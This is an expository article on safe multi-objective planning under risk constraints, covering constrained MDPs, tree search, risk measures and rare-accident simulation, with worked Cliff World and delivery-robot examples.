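# Safe planning with several objectives when risk estimates change and actions are restricted in advance

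## Planning when one of the objectives is safety

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing sequences of actions. A planner uses a model of how the world responds to each action to find a way of acting that reaches a goal quickly, cheaply or with a large reward. When the planner controls an aircraft, a car or a chemical plant, some ways of acting also risk an accident. These are often the quick and cheap ones, so safety competes with the other objectives.

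Eastwood, Alexander and Kelly (2016), in *Safe Multi-objective Planning With A Posteriori Preferences*, say that a planner with a safety objective should optimise performance while keeping the system within acceptably safe limits, and should put safety first when the two conflict. They add that the limits should leave room for a safer choice unless it is prohibitively expensive.

### Cliff World

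Their test problem is a variant of an older puzzle called Cliff World, and it is small enough to work through by hand.

```
.  V  V  .
.  V  V  .
.  V  V  .
S  C  C  G
```

A robot starts at S and has to reach the goal G. The two squares marked C are cliff. The ground slopes towards them, so whenever the robot leaves a square marked V, it slips down one square with a fixed probability *p*. The slip is added to the move, so a robot that goes right and slips travels diagonally. It falls only if it lands on a cliff square. The robot can go up, down, left or right, or end the run, and it cannot leave the grid.

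The short route runs along the cliff edge and takes five moves (up, right three times, down). A longer route runs one row higher and takes seven moves (up twice, right three times, down twice).

On the short route, only the move from the first square above the cliff can end in a fall, because a slip there drops the robot onto the second cliff square. A slip on the next move carries it onto the goal. The short route therefore fails with probability *p*. On the seven-move route, a slip can bring the robot down to the row along the edge, but only above the second cliff square, and a move to the right from there ends either above the goal or on it. If the robot adjusts its remaining moves after a slip, it never falls. The risk is exactly zero because the grid is so small, and real problems rarely have a route with no risk.

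### States, policies and beliefs

The usual model for problems like this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function, a probability distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that shrinks rewards more the later they arrive. In Cliff World, the states are the squares. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action.

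A policy is a rule that says which action to take, or with what probability, after each possible history of states and actions. It contains more than a route does, since it also covers what the robot should do after a slip. The value of a policy $\pi$ is the total reward it earns on average:

$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, \pi\right]$$

Roijers and colleagues recall that when there is a single reward to maximise, there is always a best policy that looks only at the current state and picks one action there with certainty. Limits on cost or risk remove this guarantee, and the Cliff World example below shows why.

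Often the planner cannot observe the state directly. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, adds a set of observations and a function $O(o \mid a, s')$, the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$. In place of a known state the planner then holds a belief $b$, a probability distribution over the states it might be in. Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024), in *ConstrainedZero*, give the rule for revising it after each step, which for a finite set of states reads

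$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid a, s') \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, before accounting for the observation. The factor in front weights that probability by how likely the observation is in that state, and the sign $\propto$ means that the planner rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose the robot has a 10% chance of slipping when it moves right across the slope. Its sensor detects 90% of slips but also reports a slip on 20% of moves without one. When the sensor reports a slip, a real slip has weight 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and a false alarm has weight 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Dividing 0.09 by the total weight of 0.27 gives a probability of one third that the robot slipped.

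Any POMDP becomes an ordinary MDP if one treats the belief as the state. The reward of an action is then its average over the belief, and the immediate danger of an action is the total probability that the belief assigns to states in which the action counts as a failure. There are infinitely many possible beliefs, even with only sixteen squares, so planners often approximate the belief, for instance with a particle filter, which represents the full distribution by a collection of sampled states.

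Eastwood and colleagues use computer scientist Eric Hansen's version of the POMDP, in which every action has a positive cost and a termination action can end the process from any state. They prefer this to discounting because the designer has no basis for choosing a discount factor, and because repeatedly multiplying by that factor loses information about the distant future. In their model, the cost $C(s,a)$ is a vector with one entry per objective.

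### Comparing policies on several objectives

Any two policies can be compared by cost when there is one objective, but they may not be comparable when each has a vector of costs. A policy *dominates* another if its cost is no higher on any objective and strictly lower on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates.

If slips are rare, the short route in Cliff World has a cost vector close to (5, *p*), where the entries are the expected number of moves and the probability of a fall. The longer route has (7, 0), so neither dominates the other. An even more cautious route along the top row has (9, 0), and the seven-move route dominates it because the two extra moves don't make it any safer. A robot that stops on the starting square makes no moves and never falls, so stopping there would dominate every route if these were the only two costs. A designer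 has to penalise stopping short of the goal, or compare only policies that try to reach it.

The Pareto front narrows the options, but someone has to state a preference to choose among them. They can do this before or after planning.

Stating the trade-off beforehand usually means giving each objective a weight. The planner multiplies each objective by its weight, adds the results and optimises the sum. A weighted sum of totals equals the total of the weighted sums at each step, so the problem becomes an ordinary single-objective MDP and standard methods apply. The weights act as an exchange rate between objectives. In Cliff World the short route saves two moves at a risk of *p*, so a weighted planner should take that route exactly when its weights make a fall less bad than 2/*p* extra moves. If *p* is one in a thousand, that is 2,000 moves. Few people have a view on whether a wrecked robot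 is as bad as 1,500 extra moves or 2,500, yet the answer decides the route. Roijers and colleagues point out that weighing hypothetical trade-offs can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives.

Weighting the objectives can also rule out good policies. The same survey describes a mining company with three options: a site with only one mineral, a site with only the other, and a site with less in total but some of both. The owner may well want the mixed site, to satisfy different clients. But if its yields are low enough, no choice of weights makes it the best option, even though neither of the other sites dominates it. The policies that are optimal for some choice of weights form the convex hull, which can be smaller than the Pareto front.

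Alternatively, the planner can return a set of policies to choose from afterwards. This is useful when the exchange rate is not yet known, as when a transport network must buy pollution credits at a price that changes daily. It is also useful when nobody can put a number on the preference, or when a committee has to agree on one. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) notes that the front often consists of infinitely many policies, especially when policies may randomise. In Cliff World, for example, a robot that tosses a biased coin to choose between its two routes can achieve any point on the line from (5, *p*) to (7, 0), depending on the bias. A smaller *coverage set* is usually enough, containing at least one best policy for every preference the chooser might have.

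### Two ways to write down a limit

Safety requirements are often limits rather than preferences. A regulator may demand that a system fail less than once in a given number of hours, regardless of what it could gain by failing more often. Roijers and colleagues call a constrained objective fundamentally different from an ordinary one, because any policy that violates the constraint ranks below every policy that satisfies it, however well it does on other objectives.

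The literature writes the limit in two standard forms. One bounds the expected cost. Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues (2024), in *Threshold UCT*, state it for a run of $T$ steps, with a reward $r$ and a separate safety cost $c$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma_r^t\, r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma_c^t\, c_t\right] \le \Delta$$

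An MDP with such a limit is a constrained MDP. The other form, the chance constraint, bounds the probability of failing at all. With $\mathcal{F}$ for the set of state-action pairs that count as failures, and $b_0$ for the initial belief, Moss and colleagues write

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, b_0\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{P}^{\pi}\left[(s_t,a_t) \in \mathcal{F} \text{ for some } t \,\middle|\, b_0\right] \le \Delta$$

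In both forms, $\Delta$ is the limit on risk over the whole run. In the expected-cost form, it has the units of the cost, such as minutes or pounds. In the chance-constrained form, it is a probability, which Moss and colleagues consider an advantage because industries such as aviation already state their requirements as target failure probabilities.

For example, suppose a reactor should stay below some temperature, and every minute above it has a cost of one. One policy overheats for one minute in every run. Another overheats for 100 minutes in one run out of 100 and never in the others. Both have an expected cost of one, so an expected-cost limit cannot separate them. The probability of any overheating is 100% under the first policy and 1% under the second, so a chance constraint strongly favours the second. That is the right choice if any overheating ruins the batch, but the wrong one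 if a minute is harmless and 100 minutes melt the vessel.

*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) warns that an expected-cost constraint gives only statistical safety, since it permits individual violations as long as the average cost over many episodes stays low. A chance constraint also gives only statistical safety, because it limits how often runs fail but does not guarantee that the next run will be safe.

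The two forms are also closer than some of the literature suggests. With a suitable cost, a constrained MDP can bound the probability of violation, although *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) objects that it cannot guarantee this because it bounds only the expected value of costs. *Risk-aware UAV-UGV Rendezvous with Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2022), which plans meetings between a drone and a ground vehicle, assigns a cost of one to any transition from a safe state into the failure state and zero to every other transition. If the system can fail only once per run, the total cost is one when the run fails and zero otherwise, so its expected value is the probability of failure. *Vulcan* (2018) uses the same conversion and states the assumption behind it, that failure states are terminal, which is true of a fall off a cliff but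 not of overheating from which the reactor recovers.

When the system can recover from unsafe states, a limit on expected cost can guarantee a limit on failure probability, but it also excludes some policies that meet the probability limit. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers runs of $T+1$ steps with an allowed failure probability $\delta$, and assigns a cost of $1 - \delta/(T+1)$ to each unsafe step and $-\delta/(T+1)$ to each safe one. Without discounting, the total cost of a run is the number of unsafe steps minus $\delta$. Keeping the expected total at or below zero therefore keeps the expected number of unsafe steps, and so the probability of having any, at or below $\delta$. But a policy that enters an unsafe state in one run out of 100 and stays unsafe for 50 steps averages half an unsafe step per run. With $\delta$ at 0.1, it violates the cost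 constraint even though it fails in only 1% of runs. Discounting makes the two limits correspond even less closely, by an amount that grows with the length of the run, and tightening the cost constraint to compensate makes it more restrictive still.

A more general form combines the two ideas. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) requires the total discounted cost of a run to stay within an amount $d$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For the reactor, this might mean no more than ten minutes of overheating in at least 99% of runs. The paper lets the policy depend on the trajectory so far as well as the current state, because a reactor that has already overheated for nine of its ten allowed minutes should be run more cautiously than one at the same temperature that has not yet overheated.

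A risk limit can also make randomisation useful. Suppose the limit in Cliff World is *p*/2. A robot that must commit to one route has to take the seven-move one. A robot that tosses a fair coin to choose between the routes meets the limit, with a failure probability of exactly *p*/2, and needs only about six moves on average. Kurečka and colleagues look for randomised policies because constrained problems in general need them for the best result. Other work allows only deterministic policies. *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs* (2022), for example, requires one that keeps the probability of failure within its limit over a fixed number of steps. An engineer might prefer a deterministic policy, because half of the coin-tossing robot's runs carry the full risk *p*.

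### Tree search

A computer can calculate the exact value of every state in a grid of sixteen squares, but not in large problems or most problems with beliefs. For these, many planners use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures from simulated runs. The root is the present situation, and each path down from it is one possible future. *A Survey of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods* (Browne, Powley and colleagues, 2012) describes four stages, which the planner repeats until its time runs out.

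In *selection*, the planner starts at the root and moves down the tree, choosing one branch at each node, until it reaches a node with an action it has not yet tried. In *expansion*, it tries such an action and adds the result to the tree as a new node. In *simulation*, it continues from there until the run ends, choosing moves at random in the simplest version. In *backpropagation*, it goes back up the path, adding one to each node's visit count and updating its average result with the outcome. In Cliff World, the planner might follow "up, right" through the tree, add "right" as a new node, simulate random moves until the robot falls or reaches the goal, and then update the averages for all three moves.

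To handle partial observability, Eastwood and colleagues use a tree that alternates between nodes for actions and nodes for the observations that follow, and they store a particle filter at each observation node. With several objectives, the planner passes a vector of costs back up the tree instead of a single number.

Much depends on how the planner chooses branches during selection. If it always takes the branch with the best average so far, it may abandon a good action after one unlucky run. If it spreads its runs evenly, it wastes most of them on bad actions. In 2006 Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, proposed a rule called UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), which became one of the most popular answers. At each node the planner takes the child $j$ with the largest value of

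$$\bar{X}_j + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_j}}$$

where $\bar{X}_j$ is the average result of runs through that child, on a scale from 0 to 1 with higher values better, $n_j$ is the number of those runs, and $n$ is the number of visits to the parent. The second term is a bonus for neglect. It shrinks as the planner visits a child and creeps up while the planner visits its siblings.

Suppose a node has had 100 visits, 90 to an action that averages 0.6 and 10 to one that averages 0.4. With $C = \sqrt{2}$, their scores are about 0.92 and 1.36, so the planner tries the second action again to check its value. With $C = 0.1$, the scores are about 0.62 and 0.47, so it stays with the first. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the general rule that exploration increases with $C$.

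The constants in the formula differ slightly between papers, which matters only to someone copying a setting from one paper into another's code. Kocsis and Szepesvári write $2C_p$ for $C$. Browne and colleagues also write $2C_p$ but include an additional factor of 2 under the root. Hayes, Reymond and colleagues (2022), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use $C$ and report that people often set it to $\sqrt{2}$, the value that Kocsis and Szepesvári's version gives when $C_p = 1/\sqrt{2}$.

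When time runs out, the planner drops the bonus and picks the action at the root with either the best average or the most visits. Usually these are the same action. When they differed, the Go program Erica kept searching, which raised its winning rate against the program GNU Go from 47% to 55%, according to Browne and colleagues. After acting, the planner observes what happens and can begin a new search from there.

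Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that, for problems with a finite number of steps, the probability that UCT picks a wrong action at the root falls to zero as the number of simulated runs grows without bound. However, the theorem concerns a single numerical payoff. A planner that must act within a second can also simulate only a limited number of runs, and a rare accident may not occur in any of them.

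## Why standard multi-objective planners mishandle risk

A planner can mishandle risk by adding it to the other objectives, by averaging it over many runs, or by simulating too few runs for an accident to occur. Fixing one of these faults doesn't fix the others. Even with the exact risk of every plan, a planner may choose badly because of how it adds or averages risk. A sensible rule for choosing may also fail if the estimated risk is zero only because no simulated run had an accident.

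### Adding risk to the other costs

The weighted sum is still by far the most popular way to combine objectives, according to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026). Suppose a delivery robot can follow one of three plans, each rated by its time in minutes and its risk in expected accidents per 10,000 runs. The operator allows a risk of at most 6.

| Plan | Cost | Risk | Total if w = 0.4 | Total if w = 0.5 | Total if w = 0.75 |
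|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 12.5 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 10.4 | 11 | 12.5 |
| C | 10 | 1 | 10.4 | 10.5 | 10.75 |

A weighted planner picks the plan with the lowest total of cost plus *w* times risk. Plan B is the quickest plan within the limit, and neither of the others dominates it. But B's total is no higher than A's only if 8 + 6*w* is at most 5 + 10*w*, which needs a weight of at least 0.75, and no higher than C's only if 8 + 6*w* is at most 10 + *w*, which needs a weight of at most 0.4. No weight meets both conditions, so the planner never picks B. It picks A when the weight is below 5/9 and C when it is above 5/9.

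An operator who starts with a low weight and raises it until the plan meets the limit will therefore go straight from A to C, and the robot will take two minutes longer than it needs to. A planner that stores only the weighted sum also can't check whether a plan meets the limit. At a weight of 5/9, A and C both total about 10.56, although A breaks the limit and C is far inside it. Eastwood and colleagues mean this kind of problem when they say that combining risk with other objectives loses information.

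All this assumes that the robot has to commit to a single plan. If it can choose at random, it could follow A with probability 5/9 and C with probability 4/9. The results average out, as with the coin toss between routes in Cliff World, so the mix has an average risk of exactly 6 and an average time of about 7.22 minutes. B has the same risk but takes more than three quarters of a minute longer. Roijers and colleagues show that whenever weighted sums miss a policy of this kind, some mix of the policies they do find dominates it, so on this view a robot that can choose at random has no good reason to follow B. They conclude that a planner needs the full Pareto front only if its policies must be deterministic and the user's preferences don't fit a weighted sum.

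Weighted sums can find the plans to mix, but a weight doesn't determine the right mix. At a weight of 5/9, every mix of A and C has the same total, including always following A. The planner therefore needs the risk limit to work out the proportions. Some planners, such as Threshold UCT, mix actions for this purpose.

It is also unclear whether the operator should accept the mix, since the robot follows the dangerous plan in 56% of runs. There is a good case for accepting it. Before the toss, each run has the same chance of an accident as under B, so the operator can expect six accidents in 10,000 runs either way, and the deliveries arrive sooner. If the limit is meant to keep down the number of accidents across a fleet, the mix meets it.

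The objection to the toss is that, once it is made, the operator knows this particular run carries a risk of 10 and could still switch to B or C. Sending the robot out anyway means knowingly exceeding the limit, and the operator will do so more often than not. Roijers and colleagues give a medical example, in which tossing a coin to decide a patient's treatment may be inappropriate or even unethical.

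Replacing the coin with a rota only partly helps. Roijers and colleagues describe a problem with two objectives and three actions, which earn (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) at each step. If the discount factor is above 0.5, alternating between the first two actions dominates always taking the third, without any randomness. The robot could likewise follow A on five days out of every nine and C on the other four. This might satisfy someone who objected to the coin because it was arbitrary, but it would not satisfy someone who objected to the risk on the days with plan A.

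Whether the mix is allowed depends on what the limit applies to. A cap on accidents per year allows it, but a cap on the risk of any single run rules it out and makes B the best choice. Weighted sums fail in the second case because they can never find B.

### Averaging over runs

Suppose one plan scrapes the robot's paint on every run, doing £1 of damage each time. Another does £1 million of damage in one run out of a million and none in the rest. Both have an expected cost of £1 per run, so a planner that minimises expected cost ranks them equally.

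For some operators that is correct. A company that makes a billion runs a year will pay about £1 billion under either plan, give or take a few per cent. An operator that makes a million runs will certainly pay £1 million under the first plan, but under the second it has about a 37% chance of paying nothing, a 37% chance of paying £1 million and a 26% chance of paying at least £2 million. An operator that makes a single run, and would go bankrupt if it paid £1 million, has good reason to prefer the scraped paint.

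*Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Decision Making with Distributional Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Hayes, Reymond and colleagues, 2021) gives a simpler example. A person can take a sure 10, or a bet that pays 40 or loses 20 with equal probability. Both options average 10, but losing 20 would put the person in debt, and the chance of winning 40 may not be worth that risk.

The standard way to represent such preferences is a utility function $u$, which converts a result into a measure of how good it is for the user. The planner can apply it in two places:

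$$\text{SER: } \; u\!\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \mathbf{r}_t\right]\right) \qquad\qquad \text{ESR: } \; \mathbb{E}\left[u\!\left(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \mathbf{r}_t\right)\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{r}_t$ is the vector of rewards at step $t$. The first criterion, scalarised expected returns, averages the returns over runs and then takes the utility of that average, while the second, expected scalarised returns, takes the utility of each run's return before averaging.

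Suppose the person in the example starts with 20 and has the utility function $u(x) = \sqrt{x}$. The sure option leaves them with 30, and the bet leaves them with 60 or nothing. Under SER both options score $\sqrt{30}$, or about 5.5. They would tie under any other utility function too, because SER applies the function to the averages, which are equal. Under ESR the sure option still scores 5.5, but the bet scores half of $\sqrt{60}$, or about 3.9. The bet scores lower because the square root's graph flattens out, so each extra pound adds less utility. With $u(x) = x^2$, which gets steeper, the bet would score higher under ESR, with 1,800 against 900. When the graph is a straight line, the two criteria always agree, so the distinction never arises for a planner that uses a weighted sum.

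Hayes and colleagues argue that ESR is the right criterion when the user will run the policy only once, as when a patient chooses a treatment, and that SER suits users who will run it many times. They note that research on learning with several objectives has focused almost entirely on SER.

The choice also affects whether to toss a coin between plans A and C. Under ESR, the score of a mix is the average of the scores of its parts, so a mix can never beat the best plan in it. Randomising can therefore help only if the operator judges by the utility of the average outcome, rather than of single runs, or has a limit to meet.

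To plan for ESR, Hayes and colleagues modify tree search. After each simulated run, the planner adds the simulated rewards to those already collected in the real run and applies the utility function to the total. Each node stores the average of these utilities, whereas ordinary tree search stores the average reward. The planner includes past rewards because they affect which action is best next. The paper gives the example of an investment banker before the 2008 crash, who had a guaranteed salary and a bonus that depended on returns. After a loss, the banker could still earn the bonus only by following an increasingly risky strategy.

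A second version of the algorithm explores by keeping many running averages of utility at each node. Each new result is added to each average with probability one half. To choose a branch, the planner draws one average at random for each action and takes the action with the highest. When an action has few results, its averages differ from one another, so the planner sometimes draws a high one and tries the action again. In the paper's experiments, this version did better than the previous best method for ESR. Both versions require the utility function in advance, and neither comes with a proof that it finds the best policy.

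ESR is still an average, and one could object that averaging was never the problem. Roijers and colleagues discuss a strong form of this view, Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", the idea that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number. A designer could make that number the utility of the whole run and give it as a reward at the end. This works in principle, but the state must then include everything collected so far, which can make the problem too large to solve.

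The objection does show that Eastwood and colleagues slightly overstate the point when they say risk cannot be "averaged out". The probability of an accident is itself an average over runs, with each failed run counted as one and every other run as zero. Averaging does no harm if the planner keeps this average separate and compares it with a limit. It becomes a problem when the planner averages money or time and lets a million slightly better runs offset one disaster.

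### Looking only at the worst outcomes

A designer who can't write down a utility function can use a risk measure, which summarises the whole distribution of costs in a number that depends more on the bad outcomes than the mean does. One of the best known is *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs. For a random cost $Z$,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(Z) = \min_{\lambda}\left\{\lambda + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z-\lambda,\,0)\big]\right\}$$

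The best $\lambda$ is the cost at which the worst fraction begins, and the second term adds the average excess above it.

For the plan that always scrapes the paint, CVaR is £1 at any $\alpha$. For the plan with the rare disaster, the disaster occurs in one in 10,000 of the worst 1% of runs, so those runs cost £100 on average. The worst 0.1% average £1,000, and the worst millionth £1 million. CVaR therefore differs between the two plans, but the size of the difference depends on a fraction that someone has to choose. A simpler measure, the cost that only 1% of runs exceed, would be zero for the dangerous plan and make it look better.

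CVaR is awkward for planners because the worst 1% of whole runs need not consist of the worst 1% at each step. Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search*, use the entropic risk measure instead:

$$\mathrm{ERM}_{\beta}(Z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta Z}\right]$$

They describe this risk measure as the only one that a planner can compute one step at a time, working backwards from the end of the run. When $\beta$ is close to zero, the measure is nearly the mean, and as $\beta$ grows, it gives more weight to the highest costs. Their algorithm follows ordinary tree search but estimates this measure instead of the mean at each decision. They prove that the estimate at the root converges to the best achievable value.

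The search may converge slowly, and $\beta$ is hard to choose. With costs in pounds, the plan with the rare disaster has an entropic risk of about £1.70 when $\beta$ is 0.000001, about £2,200 when it is 0.00001, and about £309,000 when it is 0.00002. Few operators could say which of these values describes their attitude to risk. The convergence bound that Santos and colleagues prove for a single repeated choice also contains the factor $e^{2\beta R}$, where $R$ is the largest possible cost. If $R$ is £1 million and $\beta$ is 0.00001, this factor is about 485 million. This is only an upper bound, and the search may do much better in practice. But it makes sense that a more cautious planner needs more runs, because its estimates depend more on the worst outcomes and it has to find them.

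### Discounting distant accidents

Discounting, which Eastwood and colleagues avoid, can greatly understate a distant risk. With a discount factor of 0.95, a crash 100 steps away counts only about 0.6% as much as a crash now. A plan with a 10% chance of crashing at step 100 therefore has a discounted risk of about 0.06%, which is within a limit of 0.1%. The planner can also reduce its discounted risk by postponing the crash without making it any less likely.

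The discounted figure is correct if, at each step, something unrelated has a 5% chance of ending the run safely. The robot then has only a 0.6% chance of still operating after 100 steps, and the plan's real risk is 0.06%. But designers seldom choose a discount factor for that reason. They usually choose one to give early rewards more weight or to keep an infinite sum finite. For runs of limited length, a planner can discount the reward and leave the risk undiscounted.

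### Accidents too rare to simulate

So far we have treated the risk of each plan as known. In practice, a tree search has to estimate it from simulated runs. Eastwood and colleagues used Cliff World to show how this can go wrong.

In the first test, the planner ran 100,000 simulations with a slip probability of 0.5. Falls were common, and the planner found a policy that avoided the cliff and included a response to each slip. In the second test, the slip probability was one in a million ($10^{-6}$) and the acceptable risk of falling was one in a hundred million ($10^{-8}$). The planner chose the five-move route along the edge, where the risk of falling is a hundred times the limit.

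The arithmetic explains why. Even if every simulated run includes the one move on which a slip is fatal, the chance of seeing at least one slip there is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx 0.095$$

So in about nine searches out of ten, no run ends in a fall. The planner then records a cost of (5, 0) for the short route and (7, 0) for the longer, safe one, so the short route appears to dominate. Keeping risk as a separate objective doesn't help, because the planner drops the safe route from the Pareto front before anyone can choose it. In the remaining searches, usually one run ends in a fall, and the planner estimates the risk at one in 100,000, which is ten times too high. With this many runs, it can't produce an estimate close to the true risk.

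How many runs would be enough? Suppose the planner simulates a plan $n$ times and never sees a fall. If the true risk were $10^{-8}$, the probability of that would be $(1 - 10^{-8})^n$, or about $e^{-n/10^8}$. To be 95% confident that the risk is below $10^{-8}$, the planner needs this probability to be no more than 0.05:

$$n \ge 10^8 \times \ln 20 \approx 3 \times 10^8$$

That is 300 million runs without a fall, 3,000 times as many as in the experiment. After 100,000 such runs, we can be confident only that the risk is below about 3 in 100,000.

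A fast program could run a puzzle as small as Cliff World 300 million times. In a more realistic simulator, each run might take a millisecond, so that many runs would take three and a half days to test one plan. Real requirements can be even stricter. Eastwood and colleagues cite IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic control systems that includes failure rates from $10^{-5}$ down to $10^{-9}$ per hour.

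Raising the penalty for an accident doesn't solve the problem, because the penalty has no effect until the accident occurs in a simulation. It can also disrupt the rest of the search. *Heuristics for Planning with Rare Catastrophic Events* (Kim, Gur and Kochenderfer, 2017) explains that the constant $C$ in UCT has to grow with the range of possible rewards. A large penalty therefore requires a large constant, and the planner then wastes time exploring parts of the tree where nothing can go wrong.

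Kim and colleagues tested this on a repeated choice between two actions, with typical rewards of about −30 and −70 and a catastrophe worth −1,000. A constant of 50 worked well when catastrophes were impossible. When both actions had a 10% chance of catastrophe, a planner with the same constant chose the better action only about 60% of the time, not much better than guessing. A constant of 400 worked in the second case but not the first. Kim and colleagues propose one rule that learns which of two constants to use, and another that models catastrophic and ordinary rewards separately. These beat the standard methods in 73% and 78% of the settings tested, respectively. But the catastrophes in these tests, with probabilities of up to 10%, were not rare compared with those in Cliff World, and both rules must still encounter a catastrophe before they can learn from it.

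Statisticians have developed ways to make simulated accidents more frequent without distorting the estimate of their probability. Kim and colleagues adapt one of these, the splitting method. The designer divides the approach to an accident into levels, and whenever a simulated run reaches a new level, the planner makes several copies and continues each one separately. If a fall required three slips in a row, each with a probability of 1%, a thousand runs at each level would produce about ten that reached the next. The planner could estimate the three probabilities separately and multiply them to get one in a million. In Cliff World, however, a single slip takes the robot from safety to the bottom of the cliff, with no levels in between, so each copy made at the edge still has only a one in a million chance of slipping.

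Importance sampling can deal with a sudden accident like this. The planner simulates a world in which accidents happen more often, then gives each run a weight to correct for the change. Let $p(s)$ be the true probability of a run $s$, $q(s)$ its probability in the altered simulation, and $f(s)$ the quantity to average, here one for a fall and zero otherwise. The estimate from $n$ altered runs is

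$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(s_i)\,\frac{p(s_i)}{q(s_i)}$$

Suppose the planner raises the probability of the fatal slip from one in a million to one half. About 50,000 of its 100,000 runs end in a fall, and each fall has a weight of $10^{-6}/0.5$, or two in a million. Adding the weights and dividing by 100,000 gives the correct probability of one in a million, with a typical relative error of about 0.3%. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 billion runs to be as accurate.

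Luo, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty*, build this into DESPOT, a planner for partially observable problems. DESPOT draws a limited number of scenarios, each consisting of a starting state and a list of random numbers that determines every later chance event. It then searches a tree that contains all possible actions but only the observations that arise in those scenarios. The new version draws more of the scenarios that matter, such as those in which a car hits a pedestrian, and reweights them when comparing plans. Luo and colleagues prove that it keeps DESPOT's theoretical guarantee for any reasonable choice of $q$, and find that it plans significantly better on suitable tasks.

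Choosing a good $q$ is difficult. In theory the best choice samples each run in proportion to $|f(s)|\,p(s)$, which for falls means simulating only runs that end in one. But to calculate those probabilities exactly, the planner must divide by the probability of a fall, which is the number it is trying to find. Luo and colleagues say that building a good $q$ by hand isn't always easy and takes detailed knowledge of the problem, and they offer a method for learning one before the planner is put into use. If $q$ gives zero probability to some kind of accident, the estimate leaves it out, however many runs the planner simulates.

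A choice that works for a single move can also fail over a long run, because the weights multiply. Suppose a robot has to make 20 moves across a slope and the planner raises the chance of a slip to one half on each. An ordinary run with no slips then occurs about once in a million simulations and has a weight of about a million. The simulations will probably never include a crossing without a slip, so the planner's estimate of the usual travel time will be useless. Raising the chance of a slip to 5% works much better. About 36% of runs then have no slips, each with a weight of about 2.8, and the planner can use the other 64% to estimate what happens after a slip.

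Importance sampling also takes the true probabilities $p$ from the planner's model. If the real slope is ten times as slippery as the model assumes, the estimated risk of a fall on the short route will be ten times too low, and more simulation will only bring the estimate closer to that wrong figure. Any method that relies on a model has the same problem, including the one Eastwood and colleagues chose, which calculates the risk from a separate model without needing to simulate an accident.

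## Giving risk its own objective and its own model

Eastwood and colleagues call their planner MOMCTS-SC (Multi-Objective Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Safety Critical Applications). It uses simulation to look for plans that take little time or few resources, but gets the probability of an accident from a separate, smaller model that it can update exactly. It rules out actions for which this probability is too high, then treats minimising the probability as one of its objectives when choosing among the rest.

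### The process, mode and risk models

The *process model* is a POMDP of the whole task. The planner runs its simulations in this model, which has to be good enough to compare plans on performance but does not need to estimate risk accurately.

A *risk model* covers a hazard such as a fall or a collision. Its states describe only what matters for that hazard, and each state has a severity. The *mode model* tracks what the system is currently doing, which determines the risk models the planner has to use. *Risk Structures* (Gleirscher, 2019) gives the example of a car's airbag, which can inflate when it shouldn't or fail to inflate when it should. Inflating by mistake is worse when a person is driving, because it can distract them as well as hurt them. Failing to inflate matters only in a collision. A planner for this car would switch risk models on and off as the car moved between manual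 driving, autonomous driving and a crash.

Mode and risk models are hidden Markov models, which are roughly POMDPs without the choice of actions. The planner accounts for the robot's actions by treating each action and its result as a single observation, such as "moved right and slipped".

Eastwood and colleagues decided against putting everything into one large model for two reasons. The safety details would be hard to find among everything else, and the planner could update such a large model only approximately. An exact update of a belief over $n$ states can take $n^2$ multiplications, because the planner has to consider every possible move from one state to another. A risk model with three states needs up to nine multiplications, while a process model with a million states needs up to a trillion.

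A planner can perform well with an approximate belief. *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, by Silver and Veness, reports that a planner that represents its belief by samples performs well on a partially observable version of Pac-Man with about $10^{56}$ states. But a belief made of 1,000 equally weighted samples can't represent a probability between zero and one in a thousand. This hardly affects an estimate of travel time, but it makes the belief useless for checking a risk limit of $10^{-8}$.

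### What the models have to get right

Eastwood and colleagues consider models adequate if they lead to decisions with an acceptable level of risk. The mode model must be acceptably accurate, because a mistake in it can switch off the risk model for a hazard that is present. The risk models must not underestimate risk. Both kinds of model must also be consistent with the process model.

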